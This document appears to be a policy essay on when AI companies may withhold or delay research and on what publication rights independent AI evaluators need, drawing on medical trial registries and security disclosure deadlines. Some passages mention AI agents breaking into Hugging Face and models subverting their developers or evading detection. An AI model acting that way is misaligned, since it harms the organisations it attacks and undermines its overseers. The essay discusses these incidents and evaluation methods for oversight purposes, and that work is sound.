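Delays are hard on scientists, whose careers depend on getting credit for their discoveries. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke protected his claim to his law of springs by publishing it as an anagram, which proved he had discovered it without revealing what it was. Wasil and colleagues propose a modern version, in which researchers would put a dated, encrypted copy of their paper in a private repository, with a statement of why they were withholding it. They would publish both once another team published much the same finding. After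 a set time, they could choose to publish even if no other team had.

This would preserve some of the credit, though the two teams would probably have to share it. Someone would also have to decide whether two findings were similar enough. Until then, outsiders might not know that the paper existed unless a public registry of restrictions listed it.

Biology has some experience with reviews of this kind. In 2011 a US government advisory board asked scientists to remove details of their methods from a paper on making bird flu spread between mammals. Leading researchers in the field also agreed to suspend such work for a year. The journal Science eventually published the paper. Wasil and colleagues think the intervention was useful because it gave officials and scientists time to write new safety standards. A similar intervention could be useful in AI, but only if someone uses the delay to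 prepare a defence.

The board would have two weaknesses as a judge of security. First, its members would be company employees, who might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper their managers wanted to publish, a danger Wasil and colleagues recognise. Second, Wasil and colleagues want the board to consider the company's commercial interests alongside catastrophic risk. This seems a mistake, because if members weigh both in one decision, even they may find it hard to tell afterwards which one decided it.

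### What researchers thought of review

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about pre-publication review. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise such review (20% strongly, 39% somewhat).

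The question described review as a strong norm or policy of having "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethics of publishing. It did not cover whether anyone should be able to stop a paper, so a researcher could agree and still oppose a veto. Hagendorff cites polls in which most researchers opposed letting journal editors reject a paper because reviewers doubted its findings were socially acceptable. Social acceptability is a weaker reason to reject a paper than danger, but these results suggest support for review could fall if it became binding.

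Zhang and colleagues also asked which parts of their work authors should share. Of the respondents, 84% said authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. Many researchers would therefore accept a partial release that withholds the model. But Wasil and colleagues' private repository is meant mainly for new ideas about how to build and train models, which the 84% wanted authors always to describe.

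The low response rate is a reason for caution, and respondents were more likely to be academics than non-respondents were. The survey also took place three years before ChatGPT. Researchers may since have become more worried about misuse, or more suspicious of companies that cite danger as a reason for secrecy.

### Compulsory review

Voluntary review can't stop an author who refuses to take part, since anyone can post a paper online. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper by Aaron Scher of MIRI, considers how governments could enforce a hypothetical international agreement to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, including research that would bring it closer.

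Under this agreement, organisations doing the riskiest kinds of permitted work would register their research plans with an international authority. They would also submit their results before publication so that the authority could check that the work was not banned. Software could do much of the checking to save time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 12 measures for monitoring such organisations, in rough order of priority. Review before publication is eighth, after measures such as inspecting computer code and placing auditors inside companies.

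The low rank makes sense, because a group breaking the rules would be unlikely to submit its results. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new techniques behind two well-known models with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every hidden set of chips that small. Compulsory review would therefore mostly affect researchers who were trying to obey the law.

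Scher warns that governments could misuse his measures to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning governments could accidentally restrict too much. He also leaves open which research the agreement would ban. The harm would depend heavily on that choice, since a ban on a few training methods would affect far fewer papers than a ban on anything that makes models more capable.

### The constitutional objection

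In the United States, compulsory review would also face the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts presume that a government order forbidding publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a scheme to classify AI research and prevent its publication would be a "classic prior restraint". Both favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacle.

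To justify an order blocking publication, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher take this test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing a secret government study of the Vietnam War.

In 1979, the US government did persuade a federal judge to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. The government could point to the destruction nuclear weapons had already caused. In September 2025, Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that AI agents can attack real organisations, but this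 is far from proof that publishing a particular paper would cause an immediate disaster.

Mark and Scher think the government would have more freedom to control the release of trained models than the publication of training algorithms. Courts would probably treat a training algorithm as speech, because researchers write algorithms partly to communicate with each other. A trained model consists largely of numbers that only a machine can use, so it is harder to call speech. Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, it might accept a licensing system with clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a judge, provided the government had to justify each refusal.

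The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private company can refuse to publish its employees' work on security grounds without having to decide quickly or prove that the work is dangerous. An American researcher is therefore usually in a weaker position when an employer blocks a paper than when the government tries to.

### Telling a security reason from a commercial one

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, among other details, because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Readers could not tell which reason applied to which detail. Giving a reason for each omission would have been more useful, even if outsiders couldn't check them all.

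Whom a company shares withheld work with is some evidence of why it is withholding it. A company worried about misuse can still show the work to vetted researchers, including some at competitors, while a company worried about competition will not want to. A company with a security reason should also be able to describe who might misuse the finding and what would make publication safe, such as a fix or a set date. The security reason is harder to believe if the company mostly withholds results that make its products look bad. DeepMind reportedly withheld some unflattering comparisons involving Gemini.

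None of these signs is conclusive. A company may have good reason not to trust a competitor's security, and some dangers have no fix. Giving up revenue to delay a release would be better evidence of sincerity, but as Hagendorff notes, a delay can also bring publicity.

Security reasons are harder to distinguish from commercial ones when the argument is about competition. If helping other companies catch up is dangerous, a training method is dangerous for the same reason that it is valuable. A company that wants to prevent a reckless race would then withhold the same papers from the same people as one that wants to stay ahead, and an outsider could not tell them apart by what they published. An outsider can at least examine a claim about misuse, because it has to involve an attacker who lacks some piece of knowledge and could do harm with it.

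Someone without a stake in the company could ask whether it would still withhold the paper if it had no competitors. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation could eventually run the review boards. The Partnership on AI suggests a pool of experts who would advise on difficult cases under strict confidentiality agreements. Either would be better placed than the company's own staff to ask this, but the public would still have to trust the answer.

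### Research that improves both safety and capability

These judgements are hardest when the same finding makes AI both safer and more capable. Better use of human feedback in training, the largest topic in Delaney and colleagues' count of company safety papers, can do both.

Suppose a company finds a training method that makes its model lie less often and solve harder problems. Publishing the method would help competitors make their models more honest, but it would also help them build stronger models sooner. The company's board would withhold the paper if it worried mainly about competition, and publish it if it worried mainly about the honesty of models already in use.

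Partial release doesn't help much here. Authors can often publish a finding without the code or the trained model, but in this case competitors need the finding itself, which might fit in a paragraph.

Wasil and colleagues would let authors appeal for an exemption if the benefit to safety outweighs the risk. This is sensible, but it gives authors a reason to present capability research as safety research. A company that wants to withhold an awkward safety finding could present it as capability research, by pointing out that it would also help competitors improve their models.

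Vetted access works better for some of this research than for the rest. Grover's developers found that if they discarded the fake articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, so a public detector could also help people evade it. The developers could give such a detector only to the few large platforms that need it. The training method is harder to share this way, because the people who could use it to make other models more honest are the company's competitors, and the company has the strongest commercial reason to keep it from them.

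## Proposed publication rights and review periods

A company with a good reason to withhold part of a paper doesn't need the power to withhold the rest, or unlimited time to decide. AI evaluators have proposed rules on what companies may remove from a report and how soon the report should be published. Medicine and computer security have had such rules for more than twenty years. Security researchers have gone furthest by setting a date on which they publish whether or not the company has replied.

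### What AI evaluators have asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI systems, publishes a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR staff contributed to it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the standard's subjects as independence, access and transparency.

Part of AEF-1 covers evaluators' conflicts of interest, since an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company may hold back criticism even when free to publish it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this part has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. In an invented example, a company offers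 an evaluator a job at four times his salary while he is still assessing it. Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 makes evaluations look independent when the industry has captured them. The gaps show that a compromised evaluator could meet the standard, but they are not evidence that any has done so.

On 18 September 2026, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let evaluators work inside the companies, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter. It had more than 100 signatories at first and, according to Reuters, more than 200 by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) starts with independence. Evaluators should keep "full editorial control", and AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.

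The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them report how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff. Readers would then learn that a disagreement existed even if the evidence behind it stayed secret. The signatories want evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and the terms of the evaluation. According to Reuters, the letter also calls for protection from retaliation.

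METR had made a narrower proposal on 28 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its post *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* covers the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need, and how investigators should share what they find. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove some of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

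METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner. This approach is useful for publication terms because it separates facts that few people would dispute from those a company will want to contest. Investigators could quickly report which models took part and which safeguards were on. A dispute over how to describe the training data would then delay only the later report.

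On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported the next day. In an October text on evaluating unreleased models, METR also asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

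Employees are more likely to mention a problem if no manager is listening. But a right to interview them privately needs to come with a right to publish the findings. Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI, for example, limits what Apollo can publish from its conversations with staff.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. In Apollo's pilot at OpenAI there are four claims, as thezvi reports:

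- training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

Agreeing on the claims in advance makes it harder to suppress a finding. If OpenAI removed the evidence on the third claim, readers would still expect a verdict on that claim and notice if it was missing. A list of claims gives less protection when the evaluator discovers a problem that nobody anticipated.

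### Comment without control in medicine

In 2020 an article in BMJ Global Health argued that funders may comment on research but should not interfere with it, and criticised a clause used by a UK aid department. The distinction is sound but hard to enforce, because an author who is free to ignore a funder's comment may still take it as a warning about the next grant. Readers can't tell whether this happened, as with OpenAI's feedback on the Hugging Face report. They could judge better if funders had to comment in writing and authors could publish the comments.

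Medical journals have a stricter rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of The Lancet and JAMA, tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data or their ability to analyse the data and publish independently. It says authors should also state the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data, writing the paper and deciding to submit it.

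The rule on data access matters because a sponsor can influence a paper by choosing which data the authors see, with little need to edit the text. AI evaluators have the same problem. If METR and Redwood had missed the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts, complete freedom to publish would not have corrected their report.

Medical editors can enforce their rules because scientists need journals. In 2001 a group of leading editors announced that they would not publish studies whose terms gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication. Yet most of the Danish trials approved more than a decade later still restricted investigators' rights to publish. Editors rarely see the contracts, so they rely on what authors tell them to enforce the rule. A similar rule would be weaker still for AI evaluators, who mostly post their reports on their own websites and don't need an editor's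 approval.

### Deadlines in computer security

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it later. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, a clearing house for such reports, normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, with or without a fix. It can move the date in exceptional cases.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes technical details. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, the team usually publishes 30 days after the fix is released, so that users can install the fix first. A maker that has almost finished can get 14 extra days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

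When Project Zero started in 2014, some makers took more than six months to fix flaws. By 2020, the team reported that makers were fixing about 98% of the flaws within the deadline. These are Google's own figures, and makers may have become faster for other reasons too, but the figures suggest that most companies can meet a firm deadline when they have to.

Since 2025, Project Zero has also announced which company and product a flaw affects and when the deadline expires, within about a week of reporting the flaw. It doesn't describe the flaw itself. The public therefore learns early that a report exists, whereas readers of most AI evaluations don't know about a draft while a company is reviewing it.

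Longpre and Appel (2025) call for similar arrangements for AI in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They want protection for researchers, a new standard for reports, and shared infrastructure for coordinating them. Their proposal is based on a paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. Coordination is particularly useful in AI because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another company's model, so several companies may need to hear about it before publication.

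Project Zero can set deadlines because it normally has no obligations to the maker. It finds flaws in products anyone can examine and could legally publish them on the first day, so the 90 days it gives the maker are a concession. An evaluator who wants to see an unreleased model has to sign an agreement first and can't impose a deadline afterwards, so any deadline has to be in the agreement.

The three fields answer the same practical questions differently:

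| Question | AI evaluation | Medicine and public health | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may review? | The company checks for confidential information, while the evaluators' letter calls for full editorial control | The funder may comment | The maker sees the report first |
| For how long? | METR's October proposal asks for "timely" publication | The journal editors set no number of days | Usually 45 or 90 days |
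| What may the other party remove? | Narrow categories, under Anthropic's terms for METR | Nothing that the authors want to keep | Nothing, though the finder may hold back technical details for a while |
| Does silence count as consent? | Open to argument if the contract says only "timely" | Authors should not need consent | Yes, in effect, because the finder publishes on the set date |
| Who settles disputes? | METR can contest a cut in public, and Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | The authors decide, and an editor can refuse a paper if the sponsor had control | The finder |
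| Must authors disclose redactions? | Yes, under METR's October proposal | They must describe the sponsor's role | Project Zero announces that it has reported a flaw |
| What about other ties? | AEF-1 requires disclosure of ownership by a competitor | Authors declare financial interests | The finder usually has no contract with the maker |

### What a fixed deadline changes

A company that must approve a report but has no deadline to respond can block publication by not answering, without giving a reason or admitting that it objects. The evaluator can't tell whether the legal department is busy or the company is deliberately suppressing a finding, and can only send reminders.

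A review deadline prevents indefinite delay only if the contract specifies what happens when it passes. A promise to respond within 30 days does little if the evaluator still needs permission on day 31. If silence counts as consent, the company must object by the deadline to keep anything out of the report, and not responding can delay publication only until then. The company's objections also leave a written record, which researchers could use to count how often companies intervene.

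The consent must also cover confidential information. Otherwise, the review clause could allow publication on day 31 while a separate confidentiality agreement still forbade it, and a cautious evaluator would keep waiting.

A company might reasonably worry that an evaluator will email a draft to someone who is on holiday and then publish customer data by accident. The contract can deal with this by naming two people to receive drafts and requiring a reminder a week before the deadline. After that, the company is better placed than the evaluator to make sure someone reads the draft.

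The right length for a review period depends on the decision the report is meant to inform. Suppose an evaluator finishes a report on 1 February 2027 about a model that the company plans to release on 1 March. A 14-day review would end two weeks before the release, on 15 February, but a 30-day review would end two days after it, on 3 March. If there is no deadline and the company takes seven months, the report would appear in September, when a newer model may have replaced the one it describes.

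Security disclosure deadlines are a poor guide to how long a company's review should last. Project Zero allows 90 days because software makers have to write and test a fix, while a company reviewing a report mostly has to read it and mark what is confidential. METR gave companies only a week with the draft of its Frontier Risk Report, after an earlier check for private information. Project Zero's seven-day deadline for flaws already under attack seems a better model, though, for reports about a danger that already affects the public.

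### Extensions and restarts

Repeated extensions can make a fixed deadline open-ended again, even if the company never asks for more than a month at a time. A contract therefore needs to limit the total delay as well as each extension.

Project Zero gives a software maker a 14-day grace period only if the maker expects to finish the fix in that time. In an evaluation, a company could similarly get extra time for a specific reason, such as fixing a weakness or filing a patent. The extension could apply only to the passages concerned, so the rest of the report would still come out on time.

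A new draft can also restart the review period. If an evaluator corrects a table on day 28 and the company gets another 30 days to read the whole report, evaluators have a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. The company should get a few days to review the changes, but not a second chance to object to the parts it has already seen.

These proposals don't prevent a company from delaying the work before there is a draft, because a review period doesn't start until there is something to review. The company can take weeks to answer questions, or hand over the most important records on the last day. METR's October proposal helps because evaluators who can disclose limits on their access can also tell readers which records arrived late or never came.

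### What counts as confidential

A review deadline does little good if the contract defines confidential information so broadly that the company can remove everything of substance from a report and still return it on time.

One remedy is a closed list of what the company may remove. According to UA.News, Anthropic can ask METR to remove information only if it falls into narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

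Even good terms may not get the most important evidence published. In November 2026, METR published the results of a long investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the work, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR told readers that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

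This differs from METR's usual assurance that redactions made no important difference. METR was able to publish an alarming conclusion and warn readers that they couldn't see some of the main reasons for it. Ajeya Cotra of METR could also say publicly that, in her view, AI had already sped up Anthropic's work enough to cross a threshold in the company's own safety policy. The right to disclose redactions worked as its supporters intended, but outsiders still can't check whether METR was right about bottlenecks.

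An analysis of bottlenecks does not seem to be customer data, legal advice or model architecture. If Anthropic made these cuts under the terms it announced in October, either the list includes unpublished categories or someone is reading the published ones broadly. A contract could reduce this problem by ensuring that the evaluator's conclusions are never confidential and requiring a company that removes key evidence to help write a summary of it, much as Anthropic did for the pilot sabotage report.

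### Losing access next time

An evaluator with full publication rights can still worry that the company won't invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this, and a publication clause can't do much about it either. A company that dislikes a report can wait for the agreement to end and then choose another evaluator. It doesn't have to explain its choice, which may have several reasons.

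OpenAI's November agreements give evaluators an incentive to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI and Transluce "share the intent" to do a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with more models, deeper access to OpenAI's tests and information on how the results affect release decisions. OpenAI has also "preliminarily agreed" to METR doing a second, broader study of its monitoring, but they still have to settle the scope. Starting small is a sensible way to run a pilot, and there is no sign that OpenAI intends to pressure the evaluators, but both will be writing about OpenAI while they hope for better access from it.

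Longer access agreements would weaken the pressure on evaluators to avoid criticism so that their access is renewed. An evaluator with a three-year agreement can publish two or three critical reports before it has to think about renewal, although it may grow more cautious in the third year. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines who controls joint tests of AI systems, recommends that access last several years and that its terms, length and renewal be written down and shared with the participants. It found no public record of the length of access or the terms of renewal for a joint test of AI agents that included Kenya.

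The letter's demand for several evaluators at each company also helps, because a company gains less from dropping a critic if others can see the same evidence. This works only if the others are willing to publish what they find. A written ban on retaliation would also help, mainly in obvious cases. An evaluator might be able to show that a company ended its access the day after a critical report, but could rarely show that the report lost it a new contract.

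### Cost, leaks and refusal

One reason to have a standard clause is that small research groups may not be able to afford lawyers to negotiate these terms, let alone enforce them. OpenAI's four assessors each had to negotiate their own terms, which differ in length, access and rules on disclosure. A standard text would save most of that work, as model clauses do for universities. Disputes would still cost money, so a quick decision by someone both sides trust would probably be more useful to a small nonprofit than a right to sue.

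Companies also worry about leaks, and evaluators can't promise perfect security. METR reported two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A veto over publication would not have helped, because attackers can steal files whether or not a report is published. A review with a closed list of redactions is enough to catch a secret that an evaluator includes in a report by mistake.

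A company can also respond to stricter terms by refusing access. This is the hardest objection to answer, because in most cases companies have no obligation to give evaluators access. If one group insists on the right to publish, the company can turn to another that doesn't, much as drug companies could take trials to more permissive medical schools. Evaluators can prevent this only if most of them insist on the same minimum terms, which is the purpose of a joint letter. A company that then refused them all would have to explain why no credible evaluator had examined its models.

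That pressure depends on customers, investors or governments caring about the answer. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but, according to Reuters, does not specify how companies should conduct the evaluations. A company could therefore satisfy that measure with an evaluator that has no right to publish.

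Some evaluators would rather let a company veto publication than get no access at all, and that may be the right choice for a new kind of test. A private report can still lead the company to fix a problem. The evaluator should at least be able to tell the public that the company had a veto, because otherwise readers may mistake a restricted report for an independent one.

### Which rules organisations have adopted

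Anthropic has gone further than any other AI company in granting publication rights, but only to evaluators it already trusts. Its terms for METR include much of what was requested in the September letter and METR's own October proposal.

OpenAI has accepted some of the same principles in its agreements with Apollo and Transluce, but not all of METR's October proposal. It said in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, says that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they may talk to, which would make private interviews less useful.

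The agreement with Goodfire is furthest from meeting the letter's conditions. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, and its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The arrangement looks much like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the letter's signatories wanted evaluators without significant business ties to the company.

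Adoption is much wider outside AI. Many medical journals follow the editors' committee, and PhRMA, the trade association for American drug companies, has long had principles under which its members promise not to suppress or veto publications. Most American medical schools say they would refuse a sponsor's veto, but the Danish trials are a reason not to treat such statements as proof of what contracts contain.

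### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration based on these proposals and agreements, and no organisation uses it. It takes the rule on silence and the limited extension from computer security, and the distinction between comment and control from public health. The closed list comes from Anthropic's terms for METR. Transluce can appeal only to people connected with OpenAI, so the clause sends disputes to an outside referee.

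Under this clause, most of a report could appear within 30 days. A disputed passage could take up to 44 days, and a passage about an unfixed flaw up to 60.

> **Publication (illustrative clause)**
>
> 1. The evaluator will send the company a draft. The company has 30 days to comment and to request redactions in writing, or 14 days if it plans to release the model within two months.
> 2. The evaluator decides how to respond to comments. The company may require the removal only of information on the attached list. The evaluator's conclusions are never confidential.
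> 3. The evaluator will send a reminder seven days before the deadline. If the company does not reply by the deadline, it consents to publication of the whole draft.
> 4. The company may ask once for up to 30 more days to fix a security flaw or file a patent. The extra time applies only to the passages concerned. A new draft does not reopen passages that the company has already reviewed.
> 5. If the parties disagree about a redaction, a referee whom both chose at the start will decide within 14 days of the deadline. The evaluator may publish everything else in the meantime.
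> 6. The evaluator will state in the published report what kinds of information it removed at the company's request and whether they mattered to the conclusions.
> 7. The company will not reduce or end the agreed access because of the evaluator's findings. If it ends access early for another reason, it will give that reason in writing, and the evaluator may publish it.

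## Public registries of publication restrictions

A good contract protects the evaluator who signs it, but readers still can't tell which other studies on the same subject a company could have kept from being published. Readers could find this in a public registry that lists which studies are subject to publication restrictions, of what kind and for how long. Medicine has had a partial version since 2008.

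### What a registry would add

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company's safeguards against misuse work, and finds ten published studies, eight favourable and two unfavourable. A registry shows that the company had the right to block publication of six of the favourable studies but neither of the unfavourable ones. It also lists five other studies that the company had the right to block, all of which finished over a year ago and were never published.

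Of the four published studies that the company couldn't stop, two are favourable and two unfavourable. The regulator doesn't know what the five missing studies found, and some may have failed for ordinary reasons. Still, eight to two no longer looks like a fair summary of the evidence. A redaction statement appears in the published report, so it can't warn readers about studies that were never published.

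Kasenda and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. An acknowledged publication restriction, like industry funding, can make a journal editor more cautious. When authors omit or misdescribe the restriction, doctors, policymakers and the people who write treatment guidelines lose that warning.

A registry would also help researchers before they sign an agreement. A university lawyer negotiating with an AI company may know only the terms that her own university has accepted. If she could see that the company had accepted a 30-day review at four other universities, she could rebut a claim that it always insists on a veto. The registry could also weaken her position if the company usually gets a veto, because the company could cite the other agreements as evidence that everyone else accepts one.

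Finally, a registry would make it easier to measure how common restrictions are. Auditors of medical protocols had to obtain files from ethics committees, often years after the trials began. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite one audit that found publication constraints in 93% of a set of Danish protocols for company-initiated trials from 2004, about the same share as ten years earlier. A registry could make this comparison possible every year.

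### The restriction field on ClinicalTrials.gov

The closest working model is the part of ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, where sponsors disclose agreements that restrict what investigators may say about a trial. Congress passed this disclosure requirement in 2007, and it took effect in September 2008.

Current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the person or organisation responsible for a covered trial to state whether the principal investigator works for the sponsor. If not, they must state whether any agreement restricts the investigator from discussing the results in public or publishing them in a journal after the trial's primary completion date, when data collection for its main outcome ends. Agreements that only require compliance with privacy law don't count.

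The legal duty is therefore to answer a yes-or-no question, and nobody has to submit the contract. The register's own form goes further and sorts restrictions into three categories:

| Category | What the sponsor may do | What the sponsor may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo of up to 60 days | Review a paper or talk and hold it back for up to 60 days | Require changes, or extend the embargo on its own |
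| Embargo of 61 to 180 days | The same, for up to 180 days | The same |
| Other | Anything else, which the sponsor can describe in up to 500 characters | Depends on the agreement |

If investigators at different hospitals have different agreements, the sponsor selects the most restrictive one. This stops a sponsor from concealing a ban on one investigator by reporting an agreement that lets another publish freely, though it can make a trial look more restricted than it was for most people working on it.

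The answer is part of the results record, which is normally due a year after the primary completion date. Sponsors seeking approval for a product can delay the record by up to two more years. The answer therefore comes too late to help patients decide whether to join the trial or investigators decide whether to sign the agreement. Sponsors who submit results in stages must update the answer if the agreement has changed.

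In *Characterizing Sponsor-Imposed Restrictions on Disclosing Results of Clinical Trials*, Williams, Tse and Zarin (2009) of the National Library of Medicine, which runs the register, analysed the first year of entries. In August 2009 the register held results for 594 studies, and in 513 of these the investigators were not the sponsor's employees. Sponsors reported a restriction in 415 of the 513 (81%). The rate was 93% where a company was the main sponsor and 13% for other sponsors.

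The categories worked badly. Only 107 of the 415 restricted studies fitted either embargo category, and sponsors put the other 308 under "other". Williams and colleagues read the descriptions of these and sorted them again. The last row of this table overlaps with the others:

| What the sponsor described | Studies | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator may not disclose results | 59 | 6 |
| The sponsor must consent in writing | 19 | 15 |
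| The sponsor may only change confidential information or delay disclosure | 103 | 20 |
| The sponsor may review and comment, sometimes with a promise to resolve differences in good faith | 60 | 20 |
| The sponsor has some control over content, of an unspecified kind | 57 | 7 |
| The investigator must wait for the combined results from all hospitals | 153 | 22 |

The "other" category covered restrictions ranging from a chance to comment to a complete ban. Counting only the official categories would have missed most of the differences that matter to an author.

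Six sponsors accounted for all 59 bans, while the 19 requirements for written consent came from 15 sponsors. Sponsors generally used the same standard text for all their studies, so the number of bans depended heavily on what a few legal departments had written. An AI registry would have the same problem if most evaluations involved the same four or five companies, and it should report the number of companies as well as studies.

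Waiting for combined results is reasonable in a trial at many hospitals, but in 65 of the 153 studies the sponsor set no time limit. If the sponsor never published those results, the investigators could have to wait indefinitely.

Williams and colleagues recommended more categories, but the form described in *ClinicalTrials.gov "Basic Results" Data Element Definitions (DRAFT)* (2013) still had the same three, as does the later version.

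### Missing and unclear entries

In *Sponsor-Imposed Publication Restrictions Disclosed on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Stretton, Lew and colleagues asked how many of the disclosed restrictions were reasonable. They took 388 trials from the register in October 2012 and compared the entries with Good Publication Practice, a set of guidelines for publishing company-sponsored medical research. Sponsors had disclosed restrictions in 313 of the trials (81%), and the restrictions in 232 of those trials were consistent with the guidelines.

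Of the other 81 trials, 29 required the sponsor's approval to publish, 7 allowed the sponsor to require changes to the text, and 6 banned publication outright. For the remaining 39, the sponsor's description was too vague or incomplete to judge. Stretton and colleagues emailed the contacts for 32 trials with insufficient information and received 15 replies, which revealed two more bans that were not clear from the registry entries.

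Stretton and Lew worked for ProScribe, part of a group that helps drug companies publish their research, so they may have been inclined to find such companies' terms reasonable. But the team reported the bans and argued that volunteers should learn of any restriction before agreeing to join a trial.

The eight known bans make up under 3% of the restricted trials in this sample, compared with 14% in 2009. Sponsors may have become less strict, but the samples also differ, since Stretton and colleagues looked only at later-phase trials first registered after November 2009. Only six sponsors were behind the earlier bans, so one or two companies rewriting their standard text could have produced much of the change.

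Neither study compared the entries with signed contracts, so neither could show how often sponsors reported no restriction when there was one. A register still makes this kind of research easy. AACT, a downloadable database of the register's contents, has a separate field for the type of restriction, so anyone can repeat the count. When that field is empty, a researcher has to decide how to treat the trial.

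### What trial registration did to selective publication

Trial registers have a wider purpose than recording contract terms. They exist to limit selective and incomplete publication, as Asiimwe and Rumona (2016) note in *Publication proportions for registered breast cancer trials*. A sponsor registers a trial and the outcomes it plans to measure before anyone knows the results. Outsiders can then notice if the trial is never published, or is published with a different main outcome.

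The best-known evidence that registration changed what researchers report comes from large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared them in 2015. Of 30 trials published before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers who have publicly named their main outcome can't easily switch to a more flattering one, which probably explains part of the fall. Other changes may also have contributed, including changes in the standard treatments that new ones had to beat.

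Registration has been less successful at getting every trial published. Of 585 registered trials with at least 500 participants each that ended before 2009, 171 (29%) were still unpublished in November 2012. Almost 300,000 people had taken part in the unpublished trials, which nobody could have counted without a register.

Posting results on the register filled some of the gap. In a sample of 400 trials, checked at least three years after their primary completion dates, researchers found results for 245. Journals had published 185 of these, and the other 60 had results only on ClinicalTrials.gov. Results typically appeared on the register about 19 months after the completion date, compared with 26 months in journals.

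*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that most trials that were probably required by law to post results did not do so on time. According to Medical Xpress (2015), 41.5% of industry-funded trials had reported results after five years, compared with 38.9% of trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and 27.7% of other academic trials.

The industry figure understates compliance, because a review of a sample suggested that 45% of the industry-funded trials had no duty to report, compared with 6% of the NIH-funded ones. If every trial that reported was required to, about 75% of the industry-funded trials with a duty to report complied, compared with about 41% of the NIH-funded ones. That assumption is generous, but the study also concluded that industry met its legal obligations more often than NIH-funded researchers did.

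COGR, an association of American research institutions, lists the law's penalties as fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of remaining or future grant money. Yet in January 2020, three years after stricter rules took effect, Moran (2020) reported in *Many sponsors still not publishing clinical data, despite new requirements, study finds* that more than half of trials were late and that compliance was not improving. Patel (2021) wrote in *Clinical Trial Data Reporting* that nearly a third never reported.

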